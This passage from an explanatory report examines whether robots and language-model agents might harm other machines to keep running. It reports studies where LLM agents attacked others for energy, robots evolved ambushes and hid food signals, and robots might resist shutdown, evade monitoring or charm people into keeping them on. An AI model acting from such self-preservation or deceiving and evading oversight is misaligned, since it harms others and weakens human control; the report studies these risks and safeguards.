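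But this advantage isn't permanent in the model. Once all the robots share a word, every accepted exchange succeeds, so sociality can only rise. Miletitch and colleagues expect the two nests to merge eventually into one peaceful swarm, long after the simulation stops. They also point out that refusing an exchange doesn't lower anyone's sociality. If robots had learned to distrust those that attacked them, the friendly nest couldn't have calmed the aggressive one. The peaceful ending depends on the rules they chose, and robots that remember attacks might remain hostile.

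### Language models that could kill for energy

Two more recent studies gave language models control of simulated agents and made killing one of the available actions. In the larger set-up, from *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), agents moved around a grid and collected energy. Staying still used one unit of energy per step, and moving used two. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or attack another agent and take its energy. The simulation is a variant of Sugarscape, a well-known model of a society that lives on a scattered resource.

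The instructions set no goal and didn't tell the models to survive. But they described running out of energy as "you die and are removed from the world", and they listed attacking and killing as a way to get more energy. The models also had to describe their "thoughts and feelings" at every step. This framing is more likely than a battery gauge to prompt a story about survival.

In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the grid. They then repeated the test, telling the model in one added sentence that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they ordered a single agent to fetch treasure from the other side of a lethal poison zone.

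| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Before one attack, an agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku instead gave energy away in 83% of trials. In many other trials, the two agents searched for energy together until both ran out.

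The instructions mention no risk to the attacker. In the hawk-dove game, this would put C, the harm from losing a fight, close to zero, it seems, so a model that maximised its own survival should always have attacked, but five of the eight models never did. However, an attack could extend an agent's survival by at most about 20 steps, because nothing on the grid replaced the energy that agents used.

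Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives language models something like a survival instinct. They take the drop in GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17% as a sign that its attacks weren't just game-playing. The samples are too small to be strong evidence. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported spread in the number of shares also fits six trials per condition, so GPT-4o apparently went from five attacks in six trials to one in six. By a standard exact test, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

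Self-protection and harming another agent also seem to be separate tendencies in the models in the table, rather than results of a single survival instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but walked into the poison every time it was told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison and never attacked. There is no clear link between attacks and capability either, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the more capable models and never attacked.

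*Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* (Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, 2026), a much larger follow-up, used GPT-4o mini, which had never attacked in the two-agent test. Attacking was dangerous here because the loser died and the winner took all its sugar, which served as energy. Over 135 runs, agents had about 376,000 opportunities to attack a neighbour and took 1.2% of them. Attacks made up 4–5% of decisions where sugar was scarcest and 2–3% where it was most plentiful.

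Agents attacked most often, at 2.6% of opportunities, when they had over 100 units more sugar than their neighbour. The rate fell to 0.8% when they had slightly less sugar than their neighbour, and rose to 1.5% when they had over 100 units less. Moroni and colleagues interpret this rise as desperation, much like Grafen's desperado effect. They think the richer agents may have been estimating their neighbours' strength, although agents could not see each other's sugar. A simpler explanation is that agents knew their own reserves and attacked more often when these were very large or very small.

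The desperate attacks were hopeless because the agent with more sugar won unless the two were within one unit of each other. An attacker with 100 fewer units was certain to die. The model had no information about this rule. A real robot with a failing motor might make the same mistake and attack a stronger neighbour, and both machines could be damaged.

In both studies, the models could attack other agents but were not told to, and they received no reward for surviving. Moroni and colleagues came closer to encouraging attacks by telling the models that agents with different "genes" were more likely to be aggressive to each other, but this explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks. They caution that such results depend on the model, the wording of the instructions and the length of the agent's memory, and that the same input can produce different answers. All the models in the two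 studies were released in 2025 or earlier, so the attack rates may not apply to the models that control robots now.

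## Survival behaviour produced by selection

The language models in the last two studies had learned from human writing, which is full of stories about survival. Robots can also come to protect themselves without learning from such stories and without any reasoning. If people or programs copy some controllers more often than others, the behaviours that helped those controllers get copied become common, and these often include behaviours that keep the robot running.

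### One cycle of evolutionary robotics

Evolutionary robotics uses this process deliberately to design robots. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea to Alan Turing in the 1950s and the first experiments with autonomous robots to the early 1990s. One cycle, called a generation, works like this:

1. Each robot has a genome, a string of numbers that describes its controller, its body or both. In the simplest experiments, the numbers set the strengths of the connections in a small neural network. They are random at first.
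2. The network connects the robot's sensors to its motors, so the genome determines how the robot reacts to what it senses.
3. Each robot, real or simulated, goes through a trial and receives a score, called its fitness.
4. A program selects the genomes of the robots with the highest scores.
5. The program mixes pairs of these genomes and makes small random changes, called mutations. The results are the genomes of the next generation.

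Floreano and Keller describe an experiment in which a small wheeled robot had a simulated battery that ran down in 50 steps, while a trial lasted 150. A black patch in one corner recharged the battery instantly. The robot's score rose with its wheel speed and its distance from the walls, and did not include the battery level. Visiting the patch added almost nothing to the score because the walls were close, but a robot that never recharged stood still for the last 100 steps.

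After 200 generations on real robots, the best ones explored widely, returned to the charging patch with about 10% of their charge left, and then drove out again. Nobody had written a rule about when to recharge. The evolved network timed the return using the robot's location and battery level.

Recharging was useful to these robots only for earning more points, just as survival is useful to Omohundro's chess robot only as a means to its goal. The chess robot reasons that it needs to stay on, but selection produced recharging in these robots without any such reasoning. If one robot in a hundred happens to go back to the charger, and such robots leave three times as many copies as the rest, they will make up 45% of the population after four generations, 71% after five and 98.5% after eight.

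The researchers expected something like this, because they had designed the arena to favour robots that found their way home. The same process would work just as well on a behaviour they hadn't thought of.

### An ambush that evolved

Floreano and Keller also describe an experiment in which robots evolved to lie in wait for other robots. Predator robots scored more the sooner they touched a prey robot, and prey scored more the longer they avoided being touched. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predators, but the predators could see prey from up to a metre away, while the prey noticed a predator only within half a centimetre.

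In one simulated run, the predators first learned to chase, and the prey later took to racing along the walls at full speed. The predators then evolved what Floreano and Keller call a "spider" strategy, backing against a wall and waiting. A predator reflected less infrared light than the white wall behind it, so the prey detected it too late to avoid it. Some generations later, the prey evolved to spin on the spot and back away as soon as they sensed a predator.

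The researchers rewarded the predators for catching prey, and a touch counted as a catch, so their results don't explain why a robot would attack. They do make the waiting in the ambush example more plausible. The predators had very simple neural networks and could lie in wait without planning, because selection had kept the networks whose waiting happened to work.

### Robots that stopped revealing food

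The robots in the experiment covered by Discover's article on deceptive robots got no reward for harming each other, but they still evolved to withhold help. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) reported the experiment in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They simulated 1,000 robots in 100 groups of ten. Each group had a three-metre square arena with a food source and a poison source, which both gave off red light. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for each unit of time beside the food and lost one for each unit beside the poison.

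Each robot could also emit blue light, which the others could see. Mitri and colleagues first made all the robots flash at random. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, making that area brighter than the rest of the arena. The robots evolved to approach the light because it showed where the food was, although no robot was signalling.

This was bad for a robot that was already feeding, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away. Mitri and colleagues then let the flashing evolve too. In each generation, they selected the 200 robots with the best individual scores, mixed and mutated their genomes, and assigned the offspring to new groups at random. They repeated this for 500 generations in each of 20 separate populations.

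The light was most informative in generation 16, and then its value as a guide fell sharply. After about 50 generations, robots were much less likely to flash near food than near poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never flashed near food.

The concealment was never complete, and 11.2% of the robots still flashed more than half of the time when they were near food. Mitri and colleagues explain that as selection reduced the information the light carried, other robots responded to it less. A robot then lost little by flashing, so selection against flashing weakened.

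"Deception" is a strong word for this, since most of the robots simply kept their lights off. The result is closer to the neglect in Yoshida and Man's experiment, where agents rarely fed their partners, than to an attack. But it developed under a score that counted only time near food and poison, with nothing about hiding food from other robots.

### When sharing evolves

Biologists have a rule for when selection favours helping others at a cost to oneself. W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that such behaviour spreads when

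rb − c > 0

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the one it helps, and r is their genetic relatedness. Costs and benefits are in units of reproductive success. Relatedness measures how much more alike the two are than two members of the population picked at random. It is 0 for strangers and 1 for clones in a large, varied population.

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots. Each population had 200 groups of eight robots, which pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward worth c or give it up so that the other seven shared a reward worth b. One output of its neural network determined which it did. A robot's chance of having its genome copied depended on its own score, so giving a reward away brought it no direct benefit.

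Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness (r) by placing copies of the same robot in a group. In a group of seven copies and one other robot, for example, two robots picked at random have a 7/8 × 6/7, or 75%, chance of being copies of each other, so r is about 0.75.

Suppose a robot can keep an item worth 1 point to itself or share it, which gives the other robots 4 points in total. In a group with relatedness r = 0.75, rb − c is 0.75 × 4 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so sharing should spread. The robot that shares loses a point, but most of the 4 points go to robots with the same genome. In a group of strangers, r is 0 and rb − c is 0 × 4 − 1 = −1, so sharing should disappear.

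Waibel and colleagues tested each combination of five levels of relatedness (r) and five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), running 20 populations for 500 generations per combination. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever r was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half of their items on average, as they had at the start, but the level drifted differently in each population.

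The robots could not recognise their relatives and had no memory of past encounters. Relatedness works much like the weight of 0.5 that Yoshida and Man put on a partner's needs, but no robot contains such a weight. The effect comes from how the researchers grouped the robots.

### Individual scores and fleet scores

Hamilton's rule also covers harm. An act that benefits one robot and harms another should spread when the first robot's gain is greater than r times the other's loss. In the earlier payoff model, a failing robot gained 41.08 points by taking a healthy robot's motor, and the donor lost 50.25. If points translate directly into copies, a theft that is certain to succeed should spread when

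41.08 > r × 50.25

so r must be below about 0.82. Even in a group of seven copies and one other robot, theft would spread. With r = 1, it would not, because the donor's loss then counts in full, as it does under a fleet objective.

Selection can favour robots that harm others of the same model in the same warehouse, because relatedness compares robots with the population from which the next controllers will come. Suppose an operator runs slightly different software on each robot in one warehouse and copies the version that delivers the most parcels. The robots are then competitors with a relatedness of about zero, however similar they look, and a version that takes motors from the others will tend to be copied. If the operator instead runs one version throughout each warehouse and copies the version from the best warehouse, a robot that takes another's motor lowers the score on which the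 copying of its own software depends.

Floreano and Keller report evidence for this from robots that foraged and signalled with lights. Related robots readily evolved to reveal where food was, although the resulting crowding lowered their scores. Unrelated robots selected on their individual scores never did. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* found the same pattern in pairs. Robots with unrelated partners evolved to help less than they would have by accident, while robots paired with clones evolved to help often.

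Unrelated robots can still cooperate if that is the only way to earn points. In another of the experiments in Floreano and Keller's review, robots earned points by pushing tokens to a wall. Large tokens needed at least two robots and earned a point for everyone in the group. When there were only large tokens, unrelated robots evolved to work together to push them in all 20 populations. When the researchers added small tokens, which a robot could push alone to earn a point for itself, unrelated robots specialised in those, while clones still mostly pushed the large ones.

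In the warehouse example, copying the controller of the robot with the best record has the same effect as selection in an evolution experiment, provided the controllers differ. The operator may not think of these software updates as selection. If the record measures hours in service but not damage to other machines, the operator is selecting for survival even when it harms other robots.

### Evolution without a task score

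In all these experiments, somebody decided what would earn points. *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, by Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, describes an algorithm, mEDEA, that has no score. Each robot broadcasts its genome over a short distance as it drives, and stores any genomes it receives. After a fixed time it deletes its own genome, picks a stored one at random, mutates it and starts again. A robot that has received no genomes stays still until it receives one.

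A genome that keeps its robot moving and meeting others reaches many robots, which gives it more chances to be picked. If it leaves its robot stuck in a corner, it reaches no other robots and disappears. Genomes therefore spread by keeping robots running and bringing them together, although the algorithm measures neither.

Bredeche and colleagues let 100 simulated robots evolve like this for 75 generations and then made them depend on food. A full robot had just enough energy for one generation, and a robot that ran out stopped and lost its genome. Food also grew back more slowly when more robots were active. The number of active robots dropped at first, then recovered with the spread of the few genomes that could cope. The robots evolved to drive towards food they detected and to travel long distances, which kept them out of areas where the food was gone. When low on energy, they favoured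 safe areas with few obstacles. The population died out in only 3 of 100 runs.

A later test used up to 20 real e-pucks, wheeled robots about seven centimetres across. The robots could sense the position of an object called the sun, which gave them no benefit. In many trials, most of them came to gather around it, because a meeting place helps genomes spread. The test showed that mEDEA works on physical robots, but not that they would evolve to feed themselves, because energy played no part in it.

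In mEDEA, every robot loses its genome at the end of a generation, however well it has done, so a genome lasts only by spreading to other robots. Selection therefore favours keeping a robot running only for as long as that spreads the genome it carries. The robots had no means of attack. If they had, a genome that made its robot stop others could have benefited, because a stopped robot collects no energy and broadcasts no rival genome. The attacker would not have permanently lost a potential host, because the simulation refuelled stopped robots, which could then receive new genomes. If the damage were permanent, attacks would leave fewer robots for the genome to spread to.

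Relatedness might make such attacks less likely, since robots that exchange genomes with their neighbours are often surrounded by copies of their own genomes. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* cites earlier work in which robots reduced their own chances of survival to help the robots they shared information with.

*An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms* (2018) describes a version of mEDEA that scores genomes on survival. Each robot scores its genome by the energy it has gained minus the energy it has lost, and genomes with higher scores are more likely to be selected. If robots could drain each other's batteries, energy taken from a neighbour would count as much as energy found on the floor.

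### Adding a task

Robots that only survive and spread their genomes are of little use. In *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014) therefore gave the robots the added task of collecting pucks. A robot passes on its puck count together with its genome. At the end of its life, a robot stops and listens for a while, then favours the genomes that arrived with the highest counts. Robots still have to get close to a listening robot to pass anything on, so selection still favours those that survive and spread their genomes.

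In 64 runs with 100 simulated robots, robots using this version collected far more pucks than those using plain mEDEA and spread their genomes about as well. The two demands were easy to combine because driving around helped with both. Haasdijk and colleagues warn that they can also conflict. A robot that concentrates on its task may let its battery run down or stay too far from the others to pass on its genome, so selection purely for the task can produce "self-destructive" behaviour.

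So a task can weaken self-preservation as well as strengthen it. But adding a task does not remove the selection for survival, and neither that selection nor selection for the task depends on what happens to a donor.

### Three risks of evolving robots

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, consider what could go wrong if robots reproduced and evolved in the physical world. They name three risks:

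- **Multiplication.** The robots could reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy and raw materials, as a plague of locusts strips a region of its crops.
- **Maladaptation.** Robots that evolve for a task could acquire habits that help with the task and harm people. They might dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tires for the rubber.
- **Domination.** The robots could become superior to people intellectually, physically or in emotional stability, and end up arranging human lives much as parents arrange a child's.

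These cases are imagined and not based on experiments. Eiben and colleagues are mainly concerned with harm to people. They also ask whether evolving robots might deserve protection from people, but do not consider whether robots might need protection from each other.

Maladaptation is the risk that applies most directly to other machines. A robot might cut up a vehicle's tire because its score counts the rubber it collects but not the damage it does, and the same gap in the score would allow it to take a motor from another robot. Eiben and colleagues add that robots might harm people who get in the way of their task. A robot blocking an aisle could be harmed for the same reason.

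Multiplication would make the contests over chargers and spares more frequent, since more robots would need the same supplies. Domination has no close counterpart among robots, because its harm is the loss of human autonomy. Eiben and colleagues also argue that robots could do serious damage with the intelligence of an animal rather than a human. The waiting predators give this claim some support.

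### How far robots still depend on factories

Software can already evolve without people. *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots* describes online evolution, in which each robot runs the evolutionary program on board and improves its own controller during a mission, without supervision. Robot bodies are much harder to evolve this way. Eiben and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no 3D printer could make a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors. The practical alternative was to print the structural parts and have industrial robot arms assemble them with ready-made components from a store.

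A 2005 machine built physical copies of itself, but the copies were identical, so there was no variation to select from. A 2015 system evolved physical robots, but it built and tested them one at a time. Eiben and colleagues expected that the first robots to reproduce and evolve at least partly on their own would arrive within a decade.

Five years later, the research still relies heavily on simulation. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) evolved bodies and controllers for object-handling robots entirely in simulation. According to the paper, evolution without simulation is still prohibitively expensive for all but the simplest robots. Its robots were made of one plastic with motors in the joints, and they could not move from place to place, so they could handle only objects already within reach.

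The survey *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) uses "evolution" more loosely, for robots whose bodies change. Most of the work it covers on physical change concerns robots that alter their shape or swap parts, such as those with interchangeable limbs on a shared core. This work doesn't involve a population of competing designs.

For now, a habit of taking parts could spread by selection only in the software of robots that people have built. Robots with evolved bodies would still need motors from human-run factories, and Eiben and colleagues propose keeping reproduction in centres under human control. If the supply of new motors ran out, the only ones left would be in existing machines, including other robots.

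## Design measures and their limits

The ambush needs all four conditions, so engineers can prevent it by reliably removing any one. They can change the robot's objective to give less weight to its own survival or more weight to other machines. They can also change its circumstances so that it never needs a neighbour's motor or cannot use one. The calculations below use the payoff model with a discount factor of 0.99 and show what a perfect maximiser would do.

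### Counting the donor's loss

A fleet objective removes the fourth condition by making the robot's decision rule count the other robot's loss, but a score for the whole group may be hard to learn from. In a fleet of a hundred robots, one wasteful theft lowers the total by less than 0.2%. A busy day or a blocked aisle could easily change the total by more, so it would be hard for a training program to connect the drop with the theft.

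A penalty for harming other machines gives a clearer signal, because it follows directly from the act. Suppose the designers charge the thief whatever the donor loses. A failing robot gains 41.08 points from a good motor, so the result depends on the donor's condition:

| Donor | Thief's gain | Charge | Net result for the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (p = 0.01) | 41.08 | 50.25 | −9.17 |
| Slightly worn (p = 0.02) | 41.08 | 33.56 | +7.52 |
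| Failing (p = 0.10) | 41.08 | 9.17 | +31.90 |

The worn and failing donors have sound motors but some other fault, such as a bad battery. The penalty deters a robot from stripping a healthy neighbour but does little to deter it from stripping a failing one. Without a penalty, an attempt on a failing neighbour is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 18%. A penalty of 9.17 for a successful theft raises that threshold only to 22%.

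An owner might want the failing donor stripped for parts, but under this instruction the robot would decide without asking. If the robot also estimated the donor's value, a low estimate would make the theft seem more justified.

A flat penalty avoids the estimate. In this model, any penalty above 41.08 points for opening another machine without permission outweighs the gain from theft, whatever the donor's condition, and the owner can still permit a particular repair. However, if the scoring system detects only half of all thefts, the penalty must be above 82.15 points, and a robot trained this way could learn to steal wherever detection fails. The penalty also does not cover harm done without opening a machine. In Steels's arena, one robot nearly ran out of energy because the other did less work.

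Fisher lets designers add costs to his formula, so they could add a term κ₄ΣΔK, where ΔK is the change an action makes to the condition of each other machine. In the earlier example of two robots that each earned 100 dollars a day, any value of κ₄ above zero would now forbid the theft. But if the thief earned 120 dollars a day with the motor and the donor had earned only 100, the extra 20 dollars would favour the theft, and the result would depend on the weights.

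Fisher wants his formula to allow such trade-offs, so that a robot isn't paralysed when every option does some harm. He expects limits on self-preservation to be "soft", much like human rules against killing. He also worries that software errors could disable these limits, or that an AI could conclude that a limit was against its interests and work out how to remove it. A warehouse robot is unlikely to remove a limit this way, but an ordinary software fault could still disable one.

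### When the donor belongs to someone else

A fleet objective excludes another company's robots, so it can encourage the theft it was meant to prevent, especially if the two companies compete for the same parcels.

A penalty can cover every machine, whoever owns it, but the thieving robot's owner would have to install it and would lose money by protecting a rival's property. Legal liability could give that owner a reason to install it. If the owner had to pay 50.25 for a healthy donor, each theft would leave the owner 9.17 worse off.

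Liability works less well when the donor is failing. The thief's owner would pay 9.17 and keep a profit of 31.90, in effect forcing the other owner to sell. That owner may have planned to repair another of their failing robots with the donor's good motor. The repair would have been worth 31.90 to them, and the compensation doesn't cover it.

A claim would also need evidence of which robot took the motor. Eiben and colleagues suggest that evolving robots should be required to carry a data recorder, like an aircraft's flight recorder. A recorder in every robot could settle such disputes. Where several companies share a building, its operator could prevent many disputes by admitting only robots with the same prohibition on opening other machines.

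### A limited time horizon

The first condition is that the robot's decisions favour its own continued operation. They will favour it less if the robot's score stops accumulating after a fixed number of steps, because the robot then has less time to gain enough from a stolen motor to justify the risk of taking it.

| Steps that count | Value with the failing motor | Value with a good motor | Theft pays above |
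|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.02 | 4.80 | 84% |
| 10 | 6.28 | 9.15 | 69% |
| 20 | 8.26 | 16.63 | 50% |
| 50 | 9.15 | 31.86 | 29% |
| No limit | 9.17 | 50.25 | 18% |

However, a short horizon also makes the robot neglect its own maintenance. Suppose a legitimate spare will arrive in five steps. With no limit on the horizon, the robot does best to stop work until then. If only ten steps count, stopping is worth 4.57 points and continuing to work is worth 6.72. The robot would keep running on its bad motor, with a 41% chance of breaking down permanently before the spare arrived.

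Fisher similarly proposes giving an AI a stronger sense of "temporariness" than people have. An AI that expected to end anyway would attach less importance to itself. He recognises the same drawback, and says the AI would also need some drive for self-preservation so that it didn't destroy itself through carelessness. But that drive would bring back part of the first condition.

### Indifference to shutdown

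Designers could also remove the robot's reason to avoid stopping by crediting it, whenever it stopped working, with all the points it would have earned by carrying on. In the payoff model, every robot would then be worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points no matter how worn its motor was, so a new motor would add nothing.

If designers credited a robot with the points it would lose in any shutdown, including a breakdown, it would have no reason to charge its battery or avoid collisions. They could limit the credit to shutdowns that a person orders. The robot would then have no reason to resist its off switch, but it would still lose all its future points if it broke down, so it would have as much reason to steal a motor from another machine as it would without the credit. The off-switch game also fails to remove the robot's reason to prevent its own breakdown at other machines' expense.

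Indifference to ordered shutdowns would be more useful in the donor, a robot whose owner has decided to strip it for parts. If it lost nothing by being switched off, it would have no reason to resist.

### Reliable supplies and locked parts

A reliable supply of spares removes the second condition, since the robot no longer needs to take components from other machines. The supply doesn't have to be fast. If the robot can stop safely and a spare will arrive in k steps, theft is the better choice only when its chance of success is above 0.99 to the power k. That threshold is 90% for a wait of ten steps, 61% for fifty and 37% for a hundred, compared with 18% when no spare is coming.

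Reliability matters more over short waits. Suppose the spare is due in five steps but has only a 50% chance of arriving, and the robot will go back to work on its old motor if it doesn't. The threshold then falls from 95% to 56%. Identical motors that have done the same work may also wear out at about the same time, so a stock that is large enough in a normal month could run out when many robots need it. A supply is hardest to maintain at remote sites, where the ambush is most plausible.

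The third condition is that another robot carries a compatible component. Manufacturers could remove this condition by making components that work only when authorised. Each motor would contain a chip that proved its identity, and a robot would run only the motors that its owner or manufacturer had approved for it, so it could not use a motor taken from another robot.

The lock protects the donor only if the other robot's policy takes it into account. A robot that had never encountered a locked motor might still remove one, disabling the donor without gaining a working part. Engineers would therefore have to include failed installations in the robot's training or program it to check for approval before touching another machine.

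Part locks also make legitimate repair harder. Makers of phones and farm machinery already lock some components, and independent repairers complain that they cannot fit a working used part without the maker's approval. In the payoff model, an owner who combines the good parts of two failing robots gains 31.90 points. A lock prevents that repair if nobody is available to approve it, or if the manufacturer has gone out of business. Letting owners hold the approval keys would solve most of this problem, but an owner who approved every swap in advance to save time would disable the protection.

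### Central reproduction sites

Eiben and colleagues propose letting robots reproduce only in centres under human control. The plan addresses self-preservation that arises through selection. Operators could count the robots, limit how many a centre made each day and test each new one before release. They could also inspect each genome before building the robot and destroy any genome that failed a safety test. A "kill switch" would halt evolution by shutting down reproduction.

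These tests would reveal a habit of stripping other robots only if they created the conditions for it. Testers would have to put a robot with a worn motor beside one with a good motor, so they would first have to foresee that one might attack the other for its motor. The kill switch would also leave robots outside the centre running. If the same centre made their spare parts, shutting it down completely could give them a new reason to strip one another.

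Eiben and colleagues warn that evolving robots may escape such controls, and expect that people will have to keep adjusting the controls, as in an arms race. They think robots are very unlikely to reproduce outside the centre. They consider it more realistic that robots would stop sharing the data people use to monitor them, so they propose the recorder. Goals that designers build into one generation could also disappear in a later one, so the centre would have to check every new robot for them. Robots might also evolve big eyes or pleasant sounds that made people fond of them and reluctant to switch them off.

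As a further safeguard against reproduction outside the centre, Eiben and colleagues suggest controlling the supply of an ingredient that robots need. This could make theft between robots more likely, because every working robot would contain the ingredient and a robot that couldn't get it from people could only take it from other robots. The measure would be safer if the ingredient stopped working when removed without permission, as with a part lock.

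Central reproduction would not settle who is responsible when a robot does harm. Eiben and colleagues draw on a theory of responsibility that requires at least one person to understand both how the process works and its moral significance. They admit that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough. An owner whose robot had evolved to steal could be made to pay for the damage, but might not know where the behavior came from or how to remove it.

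### Many robots as one individual

Fisher suggests building an AI as a single individual with many bodies, like an ant or honeybee colony whose members are largely replaceable. The bodies would share all their experiences, and speaking to one would be speaking to the whole. Losing a body would not threaten the individual, so it would have little reason to protect any particular robot at another's expense. This design removes the first condition for each body. It goes further than a fleet objective, which can leave every robot to make its own decisions.

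But self-preservation could reappear at the level of the colony. Two companies' fleets would act as two separate individuals, and each could gain by taking parts from the other. Ant colonies fight one another even though the ants within each colony cooperate closely. Combining fleets into larger colonies would leave fewer rivals, but competing companies are unlikely to merge the software that runs their businesses.

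Within one fleet, the proposal makes wasteful theft unlikely, but like a fleet objective, it could still allow a working robot to be stripped for a net gain. The proposal also depends on communication. A robot that lost contact would have to make its own decisions, and its engineers would have to decide in advance how much it should then do to survive.

### Explicit ethical rules

Designers could also give a robot explicit rules about how to treat others and have it check each action against them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) built such a robot and then showed how easily they could make it act against the one it was helping.

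They used two Nao humanoids, each 60 centimetres tall, in an arena with two positions that served as buttons. One button was correct and the other was wrong. The first robot knew which was which, while the second stood in for a person who did not. About once a second, the first robot's software considered five actions, which were to do nothing, go to either button, or point at either button. It extended the "person's" current movement to predict where both robots would end up, and gave each of them a score:

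q = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(d − 0.25)</sup>)

Here d is the predicted final distance from the wrong button. A robot that ends up on the wrong button scores 0.08, and the score approaches 1 as the distance grows. The software then chose the action with the best overall value, provided the best and worst differed by more than 0.2. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three definitions of that value, changing a single line of code each time:

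- **The "person's" score.** The robot pointed to the correct button when the "person" headed for the wrong one, and otherwise left them alone.
- **The robot's own score.** The robot went to the correct button itself and ignored the "person".
- **The "person's" score with a minus sign.** The robot pointed to the wrong button when the "person" was heading for the correct one. It gained nothing by this.

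Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the abilities a robot needs for ethical behaviour can always serve unethical ends. A rule that counted the donor's loss would remove the fourth condition, but applying it might require the robot to predict where its neighbours were going and what would harm them. If the rule were missing or reversed, the same predictions would help the robot choose where to wait in ambush. A delivery robot that only avoids obstacles could not do this nearly as well.

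Vanderelst and Winfield are mainly concerned about unscrupulous manufacturers and hackers, who would cause harm deliberately rather than unintentionally. Their trials show how small a change can make a robot harmful, but not how likely that change is to happen by accident. The software also relied on the assumption that the "person" would always follow the robot's pointing, which made deception unusually easy. Still, a programming error could make the same change by reversing a sign, and so could a mutation in an evolving population.

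"The Dark Side of Ethical Robots" considers requiring each robot to authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server, with a failed check disabling the robot. It argues that this would be unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and calls for regulation and legislation instead. The check should work better against accidents, since a random error is very unlikely to produce rules that pass. However, a robot at a remote site might lose its connection and shut down, and any neighbour still running could then easily take its parts.

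### What safety standards cover

Current safety standards deal mainly with harm to people. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, is meant to protect adult workers in workplaces that exclude the public. In its first part, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) added requirements for cybersecurity and for robots that share tasks with people. ISO 10218 builds on ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, which excludes damage to property, including donor robots (ISO, 2010).

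Many of the robots that might ambush other machines are also outside the scope of ISO 10218. Part 1 excludes the hazards of movement when a robot is part of a driverless industrial truck. Part 2, which covers complete installations, excludes underwater and space uses (ISO, 2025), where a robot may wait longest for a spare part.

Personal care robots are a partial exception. ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) includes property and domestic animals, "where appropriate", as "safety-related objects". The standard covers robots such as mobile servant robots in homes, but not industrial robots. Its replacement, now in the final draft stage, will also cover commercial service robots, with requirements based on physical contact between robots and people.

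European law comes closer to ruling out the ambush. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The first article of the Machinery Regulation also extends protection to property "where appropriate". But its detailed safety requirements define a hazard as a possible source of injury or damage to health, and this definition does not cover damage to a stripped robot.

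One of those requirements should still prevent the ambush if manufacturers follow it. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must not act outside its "defined task and movement space". *Mähroboter*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, gives the example of a robot mower that must not decide to mow the pavement too. The limit on space would not protect a second mower on the same lawn, but the limit on tasks should, because dismantling other mowers is not part of cutting grass. The task limit would help less with a maintenance robot whose task is to replace motors, unless the manufacturer had also specified which motors it could take.

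The European Union applies these requirements only where the corresponding hazard exists. A delivery robot that works near people can injure them, so the limit on its task would apply. It is less clear that this limit would apply to robots at a site with no people. Manufacturers must also assess the risks from interactions between machines that work together as a single whole, and this duty may cover a closely coordinated fleet. Robots from two rival companies that happen to meet in an aisle would not count as a single whole.

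Other requirements would help indirectly. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command, so designing a robot to resist shutdown would be unlawful. Machines must also record changes to their software, which could help an owner find out whether somebody had altered a rule against harming other robots.

ISO 12100 is also unlikely to cover donor robots soon. ISO is revising it, and the draft scope in BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* adds machine learning and cyberattacks but still excludes damage to property. Certifico's *ISO 12100:2010 in revisione* (2026) reports that voting on a third draft closed on 15 September 2026 and that publication in 2026 is doubtful. However, according to a note in the draft, the same risk assessment method can be equally effective for damage to property. A manufacturer could therefore include the loss of a neighbouring robot in its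 own assessment before a standard requires it.
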